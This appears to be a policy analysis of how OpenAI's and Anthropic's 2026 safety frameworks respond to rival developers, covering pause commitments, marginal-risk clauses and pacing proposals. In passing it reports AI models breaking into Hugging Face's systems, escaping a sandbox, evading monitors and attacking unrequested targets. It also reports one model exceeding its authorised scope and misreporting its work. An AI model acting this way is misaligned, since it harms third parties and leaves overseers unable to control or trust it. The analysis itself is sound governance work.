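The clause also covers AI self-improvement, but a rival's carelessness is a poor reason to relax safeguards against losing control of an AI. The first condition should rule out relaxing them, unless OpenAI dismisses the risk it adds as a small share of the total.

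### Releases that may have met the trigger

Grok 4 is a plausible candidate from 2025. xAI released it that July without publishing a safety report. In August the company reported in a model card that Grok 4 had outscored human experts on a virology troubleshooting test. It also described filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. The test scores suggest that Grok 4 may have reached OpenAI's High threshold, though a test of knowledge does not prove that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. Outsiders had little evidence about Grok 4's safeguards in July and had reason to think by August that it had some, so the evidence at neither point rigorously confirmed that comparable safeguards were missing.

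The lack of safeguards is much easier to establish for open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals and the developer cannot monitor what users do. Their capability is uncertain. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible and found that it still did not reach High. OpenAI also found that this version was at most slightly better at biology than other companies' open models, which implies that those models were below High as well.

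That comparison counted in favour of releasing gpt-oss, so OpenAI was already using marginal risk in a release decision. It did not need section 4.3 to do so because the model was below the threshold.

If the best open-weight models are months rather than years behind closed models, some had probably caught up by the autumn of 2026 with the models that OpenAI first treated as High in July 2025. This is the strongest argument that the clause's trigger has been met, but it is inferred from the pace of progress, and OpenAI would need direct tests to confirm it.

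The clause also covers models that a rival has developed but not released. In the summer of 2026, during a test of its hacking ability, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found evidence that its models had breached real-world systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI could have argued that a rival had developed a dangerous system without adequate containment, but it could not credibly have called Anthropic's safeguards worse, because its own containment had failed too.

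### What OpenAI did with its own dangerous models

OpenAI appears never to have announced an adjustment under the clause. The clause requires OpenAI to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, so the company has either not made one or broken its own rule. Its treatment of its own models suggests it has not made one.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High for biological and chemical risk. It chose that classification as a precaution, without proof that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company has strengthened its protection against cyber misuse with each launch since then.

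On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to Astra and to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, starting it on 28 August. It also isolated its research systems further and monitored Astra whenever the model used tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring during training and testing used computing power equal to about 20 percent of that being monitored.

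Version 2 required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical cyber model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI continued some Astra training under stricter controls while it was still defining and introducing those safeguards, so it is debatable whether it fully followed the rule. But it had only preliminary evidence at that stage, and it was clearly adding safeguards.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. This can help defenders keep up with attackers without lowering the safeguards for everyone.

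OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, justified the release by Astra's own safeguards and behaviour and did not cite a rival's weaker protection. It also reported that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instructed it to. In August, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki did mention competitors, telling reporters that OpenAI had to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". He cited this as a reason for urgency in safety work, which is the opposite of how the clause would use a rival's progress.

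### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

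OpenAI gave up a commercially attractive release, at least for a time, because of its own standard. The comparison Jain described was also with OpenAI's previous model, not a competitor's. If a company refuses to release anything less safe than its last model, a rival's carelessness can't lower its standard.

However, the decision is only weak evidence about how OpenAI would treat the clause. No rival had released a model without comparable safeguards, and the problem was the model's own conduct, which a rival's lack of safeguards would do little to excuse. The commercial harm was also limited because OpenAI still had new products to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before. A harder test would be a flaw in OpenAI's only competitive model while a rival was already selling a better one.

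### A second framework without the clause

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published another policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework does not repeat the clause. If a model's remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not release it without further safeguards, and there is no exception for when rivals lack comparable safeguards. Competitors may still have some influence, because OpenAI lists "market analyses" and "insights from other deployed models" among the sources for its risk assessments.

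The new policy also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI could therefore conclude that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm as the older document defines it, and still find the risk unacceptable under the newer one.

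This could matter legally because OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as the one that SB 53 requires it to write and follow. If OpenAI used the clause in the Preparedness Framework, it would still have to satisfy the Frontier Governance Framework, which contains no such clause. How much protection that gives depends on what level of risk OpenAI itself judges acceptable.

The clause nevertheless appears to remain in force. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new policy, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, but the September announcement about Astra still linked to the April 2025 version. None of the safety announcements OpenAI published between 7 October and 9 November included a replacement.

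OpenAI had expected to finish updating its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level before the update was finished, so OpenAI released the model, its most dangerous to date, under a framework that still contained the clause on rivals without comparable safeguards.

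## Anthropic's 2026 commitments related to competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It omits the earlier promise to pause whenever safeguards lagged behind a model's abilities, as well as the footnote that would have let Anthropic weaken its safeguards because of a careless rival. Anthropic now promises a fairly modest set of safeguards whatever its rivals do. It promises more, including delays, only in certain competitive situations listed in an appendix.

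### What replaced the promise to pause

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic lists both for four dangerous capabilities.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
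| Helping expert teams make new types | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses of the model, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security at RAND's level 4 |
| Sabotage by AI systems that have wide access | Publish the systems' abilities and behaviour and how Anthropic monitors them | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
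| Automating or greatly speeding up research | Ambitious security research, full records of AI development, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour | A strong argument that covers top-tier states, malicious insiders and AI systems with dangerous goals |

Anthropic's plan and its recommendation are nearly the same for known weapons, and Anthropic expects to keep meeting both. They differ most on automated research, where Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to withstand even its own chief executive but declines to guarantee unilaterally how safe such advanced AI will be.

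Cooperation would also make part of the recommended security cheaper, because developers in the same credible safety regime would not need to guard their model weights against one another.

Anthropic publishes many of its own plans as goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It grades its progress on them but describes them as "not hard commitments". One goal was to develop an in-house method for defeating Claude's weapons filters that would outperform all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Nonbinding goals can therefore still lead to work, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, notes that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments it makes regardless of what competitors do.

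### If the careful stop

Anthropic's main argument is that the total danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused to add safeguards and the others carried on without any, the least careful companies "would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan made the same case to TIME when the policy came out, saying that Anthropic would not have helped anyone by stopping training models while its competitors raced ahead.

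When it announced the policy, Anthropic also described some practical difficulties. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the models are safe, but the tests do not show that they are dangerous either. Laboratory trials would provide better evidence, but newer models are out by the time a trial ends. This uncertainty makes it hard for Anthropic to persuade the rest of the industry to stop. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as AI approached dangerous thresholds, but the American government had turned towards competitiveness instead. Some of the strictest safeguards may also be beyond any single company. RAND considers its own level 5 security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, impossible at present.

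Anthropic had left the safeguards for its highest safety levels largely undefined, so it could have defined them leniently and technically kept its promise. It rejected this option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also made the change because the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would require expensive safeguards or a pause.

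Anthropic's main argument depends on how much good a careful developer does by staying at the frontier. In the earlier example of five equally risky developers, the total risk fell from 9.6 to 7.8 percent if one of them stopped. Stopping would make the world less safe only if it made the other four, as a group, nearly a quarter more dangerous. That is conceivable if the most careful company leaves for good and takes its research and influence with it, but much less plausible if it delays for a month or two. The argument is therefore a better reason for limiting the length of a pause than for having no general duty to pause.

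A pause might also change what competitors do. Williams and Freund think it would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and that it could have prompted action on the collective problem.

### The three scenarios of Appendix A

In Appendix A, Anthropic commits itself to extra care in three scenarios.

| Scenario | What must be true | Evidence required | What Anthropic must do |
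|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will imminently develop one, and no competitor will soon have one | Clear evidence about competitors | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Strong evidence about all of them | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
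| General upleveling | One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence about that safeguard | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

All three are raising clauses. To see how the first two work together, suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model, needs nine months to make it safe, and is six months ahead of its nearest competitor. It must wait until the competitor catches up six months later. If Anthropic then has strong evidence that the competitor's model is well protected, it must keep waiting until its own is protected at least as well. If the competitor has been careless, the duty to delay ends three months before Anthropic's safeguards are ready.

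Anthropic's duty as a leader takes effect only with clear evidence that nobody else is close, but it lapses as soon as Anthropic "no longer believe[s]" that its lead is significant. It also applies when caution creates the least competitive disadvantage. In the 2013 model of an AI race, a team that can see it is far ahead chooses total safety out of self-interest. The promise is still useful because real companies have investors and customers to satisfy even when they are ahead, but rivals can learn little from it about how Anthropic will behave in a close race.

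The commitment to match careful competitors is more useful for that purpose. It is a true conditional promise, and its trigger is sensible because competitors only need to show what they have done, without promising anything. Anthropic also says it intends to invest in "legible demonstrations" of its own safety work. If it does, the companies need not all wait for someone else to go first.

The wording still gives Anthropic considerable discretion. Anthropic has to match a competitor's "overall risk reduction posture" only as far as it can tell, so it could decide that better filters make up for weaker security. If competitors differ, it is unclear whether Anthropic must match the best of them or only the worst that still has a strong argument. A single competitor without such an argument releases Anthropic from the commitment, and it is also unclear whether every competitor is ever likely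 to have one.

General upleveling covers more ordinary cases and applies whether or not anyone has a highly capable model. If OpenAI found a filter that caught far more jailbreaks for the same computing power, Anthropic would have to try to do as well. Williams and Freund consider this commitment a valuable addition that supports a race to the top, and would like other companies to copy it. But the commitment has a cost limit, so Anthropic would have no duty to match a safeguard if doing so would cost it three times as much as it costs the competitor.

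Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. The Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job includes interpreting the policy, will probably make that judgement. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but it does not evaluate the substance of Anthropic's decisions.

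### A close race with one careless rival

Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all within weeks of a highly capable model. One competitor can show that its safeguards are strong, and the other has hardly any. The first commitment does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead. The second does not apply because one competitor has such weak safeguards. Anthropic might have to copy a good safeguard from the other competitor, but it would not have to delay to do so. Under Appendix A, Anthropic therefore has no duty to delay, even though this is probably the most dangerous situation in the three companies' race.

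The result is the same if both competitors are careful but one keeps its safeguards secret. Anthropic then doesn't have strong evidence about every competitor, which counts in favour of going ahead.

Under the 2024 footnote, Anthropic could also have lowered its safeguards in response to the careless competitor, but only by invoking the footnote and accepting the duties attached to it. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others fell short, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. The new policy is better than the footnote in one respect, because Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections for weapons risks whatever competitors do.

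After readers asked about cases outside the three scenarios, Anthropic added a clarification in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2 April 2026). On its policy page, Anthropic explained that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, as it already was under version 3.0. In the current text, Anthropic goes slightly further and states that it "would strongly consider" pausing to improve the safety of its models in cases that Appendix A does not cover.

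Anthropic is free to do this but not obliged to, so a competitor cannot count on it. In November, the company took a step of this kind. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

### What counts as highly capable

Both duties to delay depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic has redefined twice. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI improves. The two differ because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

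In April Anthropic based the threshold on the rate of progress and gave two ways to meet it. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to double, for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automated research. Doubling means that two years of normal progress happen in one. If computing power and training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and the gain in a year at the doubled rate is 81-fold.

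Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dated 8 July, made the second route harder to satisfy. In April, Anthropic compared progress only with what it would expect without much help from AI. Now progress must also be twice the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Suppose AI once improved ninefold a year and would have slowed to threefold by now without AI's help, but that help has kept it at ninefold. Progress is then double the expected rate, since two years at threefold make ninefold, and might have met the April definition. It fails the July definition because it is no faster than before. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace may continue without speeding up.

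Version 3.4 appears to have remained current into the autumn. Zinner (2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*) reports that the newest item on Anthropic's policy page in mid-November was an August Risk Report.

All these definitions concern research. A model that could help terrorists make a pandemic virus does not count as highly capable unless Anthropic also judges that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. Until then, neither duty to delay applies, however careful competitors are, and the only protection the policy guarantees is Anthropic's own plan for that kind of weapon.

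### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

Zinner traces how Anthropic came to judge that it had met the threshold. In its August Risk Report, which covers models as of 15 July, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. In an early amendment to its share-sale prospectus, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In another amendment, filed on 10 November, it reported that it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models.

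The evidence was close to the threshold well before then. METR, which examined confidential data at Anthropic, calculated from the unredacted report that the speed-up by July was a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that conclusion. AP (2026) reported METR findings that by the autumn Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That figure alone would not show whether the models had crossed the threshold, because a company can also speed up by hiring people and buying computers.

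Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, but the published conclusions reassure rivals less because the evaluators were quite uncertain how to interpret the evidence.

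The determination's effect on Appendix A is also unclear. Anthropic does not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, crosses the threshold, though it calls that assessment uncertain. The duty of a leader would therefore apply only if Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, and the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or when they will arrive. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

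Even if such a model is imminent, Anthropic would need clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. It cannot observe OpenAI's or Google's internal development, and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September makes a comfortable lead doubtful. Unless Anthropic also has strong evidence about every close competitor's safeguards, it has probably reached the capability Appendix A was written for under competitive conditions in which the appendix requires no delay.

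Some of Anthropic's plans do not depend on what competitors do. At this threshold, it promises to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It must also have an outside expert review any Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions.

### Arguing from marginal risk

Anthropic may also use its Risk Reports to argue from marginal risk. It publishes a report every three to six months and must explain in it why the benefits of its models justify their risks. It has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

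Two conditions bring extra duties. Anthropic must have concluded that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it must be relying partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It then has to disclose

- how its models and safeguards, present and future, compare with those of relevant competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
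- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, including its dealings with policymakers and other developers.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk played a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. This gives the Trust more power than the 2024 footnote did, which only required the board to consult it. The later version 3.2 also lets the Trust demand an outside review of any Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers.

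These are the strictest procedural conditions that any of the three leading developers has attached to such an argument. Google need not announce that a competitor's weak safeguards influenced a release, and OpenAI's leadership can adjust safeguards without the board's prior approval. But Anthropic's conditions apply more clearly to the report than to the decision to release a model. Reports come out months apart, and the policy does not say that the board and the Trust must approve one before Anthropic releases the model. Anthropic also decides whether a comparison with competitors played a "major" role or only a part. If it played only a part, Anthropic must make the disclosures but does not need the approval.

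For two of its main risks, the August report suggests, Anthropic did not need to argue that its competitors are just as dangerous. On automated research, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from its July models to be low, and METR agreed. On misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on eight claims, none of which is a comparison with competitors. They include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misbehaviour it knows about. A company that finds its absolute risk low does not need the comparison, so the procedure will not be seriously tested until Anthropic finds the risk high and wants to continue.

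Anthropic's threshold for new types of weapon uses a baseline with a fixed date, as Anthropic did in 2024, so the comparison doesn't shift as newer models are released. Since May, the threshold has been defined by what a team could do with, for example, only the best AI models of 2023.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, agrees with the critics about what changed, and called the move away from implied unilateral commitments to pause the biggest change in the policy. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he defends the move on the grounds that nobody yet knows enough to choose binding commitments wisely, and that Anthropic had chosen some badly. Karnofsky also did not think Anthropic should slow down merely because it could not prevent theft of its model weights, even after reaching the old policy's most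 advanced research threshold. He does not rule out a unilateral pause and has written down for himself the circumstances in which he would favour one.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts much of this. He thinks it is better to drop a commitment openly than to break it quietly just before a release, and he does not want Anthropic to make a senseless pause just because it said it would. But he argues that Anthropic broke promises that people relied on, making it harder for others to trust the company and for developers and governments to coordinate. He sees a pattern, because many people had earlier believed that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and some had made major life decisions based on that belief. He wrote that from now on there are "no commitments, only statements of intent".

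Williams and Freund argue that the 2024 footnote already made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, which is partly why the change worried them less. Mowshowitz saw the footnote as an exception for emergencies, quite different from holding back only if everyone relevant signs on. His view is more convincing because the footnote depended on a dangerous competitor. Under the new policy, Anthropic can be the first to cross a threshold, with no such competitor in sight, and still have no duty to delay unless it has clear evidence of its lead.

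Anthropic's staff had also encouraged the stronger reading. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, once told a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic committed to pausing were "very clear". He has since replied that he meant the policy showed clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled employees comparing the policy to Ulysses at the mast. He told Mowshowitz's readers that employees had also said to him that they aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not. That level of security is now a recommendation for the industry. Habryka nevertheless thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he considers unworkable, but should be held to account for making the promise.

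Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, conceded that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop. He described the new policy as an attempt to find out which firm commitments have the most leverage, and pointed to its greater transparency and the role of outside reviewers. Habryka objected that a commitment is not firm if the company is only trying it out. This objection is hard to answer for the promises about competitors, which are valuable only if rivals believe Anthropic will keep them. It is weaker against Risk Reports, because published reports are useful even if Anthropic later stops writing new ones.

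Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options if it could not get its safeguards ready in time. The first was to pause and fall behind. The second was to use the footnote, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. The third, which they prefer, was to drop the promise, explain why, and add new ways for outsiders to judge its conduct.

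Williams and Freund still had several worries. If Anthropic discloses a high risk in a Risk Report and justifies a release anyway, this will not cause the alarm that breaking a promise to pause would have. Other companies might cite Anthropic's retreat as a reason to weaken their own frameworks without becoming more transparent. Anthropic also sets its own goals and mostly grades its own work. If collective action really is the problem, they thought Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation, although they recognised that the politics are difficult.

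Anthropic already had a goal of publishing proposals for laws that become stricter as the risk grows. In October it added another, to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic would be willing to stop, but he promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself.

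## Offers in 2026 to slow down if rivals verifiably do the same

Just over three months after dropping its general promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it would probably pause if its competitors did. By the end of November, OpenAI had proposed capability limits for the whole industry, and both companies had held back some of their own training. These offers need more than better wording to work, because companies cannot easily tell whether their rivals have stopped, and American law may forbid them from agreeing to stop.

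### Anthropic's offer in June

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is an essay about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published it on 4 June for the company's research institute. By then, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to Fortune (2026).

At the end of the essay, Anthropic wrote that if developers had a way to check on one another, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, lists Anthropic's conditions. Several well-resourced labs in more than one country would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to confirm that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to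 specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic left those details open, but promised to help build the verification systems and to discuss coordination with policymakers and other companies.

The offer does not bind Anthropic yet. "We expect" is a forecast of what the company will do, and the forecast depends on systems that do not exist. The offer also differs from Appendix A of Anthropic's policy, under which competitors have to show good safeguards but do not have to slow down.

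Anthropic says it would be careful if it were sure that its rivals were being careful, which is what a company would do in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. The offer alone proves little, because in both games a company does better when its rival is careful, so a company that secretly meant to rush would have the same reason to make it. Verification removes this doubt, since a company that could see its rival still training would not stop.

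### A petition, and two pauses at OpenAI

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signers in one version and 1,386 in a later one. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers included Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, but their signatures did not commit their companies to anything.

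John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. This is useful in an assurance game, where two companies that would both prefer to be careful may rush because each misjudges what the other wants. Schulman also hoped that the companies would start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

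OpenAI's August text on pacing model development was about the training pauses, described earlier, that it made in response to Astra and the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI paused because of the danger of its own models, and the pauses did not depend on a rival doing the same. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, after an AI agent escaped its sandbox, and that this came "at a real competitive cost".

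These pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its work for a few weeks without any agreement. The case for coordination therefore has to be about longer slowdowns, in which a company could fall behind its rivals.

### Amodei's three steps and the White House Accord

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

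Amodei saw little point in the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they are, while training continues.

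Only the first of the plan's three steps binds anyone. Whatever other companies do, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators such as METR continuous access to its work, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how the company trains them. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei called the first step the key to verifying any promise about pace, and Anthropic committed to it before it had a deal to offer.

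At the end of September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies at the White House meeting as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and reports that the White House was considering giving the framework legal force.

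The reported commitments cover how each company supervises itself and who audits it. They do not limit how fast a company may develop AI, or release one signer if another breaks its commitments. In this respect the Accord resembles the 2024 Seoul commitments, but it adds outside audits that could give companies some evidence about one another.

### Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay and OpenAI proposed common limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic had also begun to act on some of these ideas alone. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that the company had put off its next model's pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of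 text, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Anthropic will also try a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

Neither measure depends on what competitors do. But Amodei also wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In June, Anthropic had expected to pause temporarily if others verifiably did. The two positions are compatible if Amodei was rejecting only a permanent pause or a pause under present conditions. A competitor considering the June offer would still want to know whether it stands.

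The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its own model to estimate the effect of these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that delaying the training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The model accounts for Anthropic's continued research and development during the delay, and Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates the effect.

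A company can make up most of a delay if it keeps improving its methods in the meantime. Suppose that better methods double what it gets from the same computers every six months. A run that starts six weeks late will then be about 17 percent more effective, so the model will arrive later but be better than the one the company would have trained in November.

The estimates for the waiting periods are larger because the wait applies again and again.

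| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
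| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges. Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that the effect is small because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two hoped for in the September essay.

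Anthropic's delay could still be useful as a signal to its rivals. A precaution that requires a real sacrifice is better evidence of caution than a promise, because a company that meant to rush would be unwilling to make that sacrifice. But Anthropic seems to have given up little. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay loses a few days of progress, and Parekh, citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. The 14-day wait may be the more useful experiment. Lifland values it partly because it lets a company practise a method it might later need on a larger scale.

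### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on the same day that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The companies could loosen these limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but they would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to Constantin, OpenAI argued that the rules have to be shared so that cautious companies are not left behind.

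OpenAI wants to measure progress towards a limit partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in four, its perplexity on that word is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Researchers usually report the logarithm of the average perplexity, which they call the loss. Lower is better for both.

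Pachocki had suggested the measure eight days earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that OpenAI published its own scores for the first time. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while the latest models score below 0.8. Perplexity cannot be below 1, so these scores must be its logarithms. If they are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was in effect guessing among 2.7 options and the newest models among about 2.2. This small drop separates a model that could converse fluently from models that produce results on open mathematical problems. A limit would therefore require very precise measurements, with all companies testing their models on the same text.

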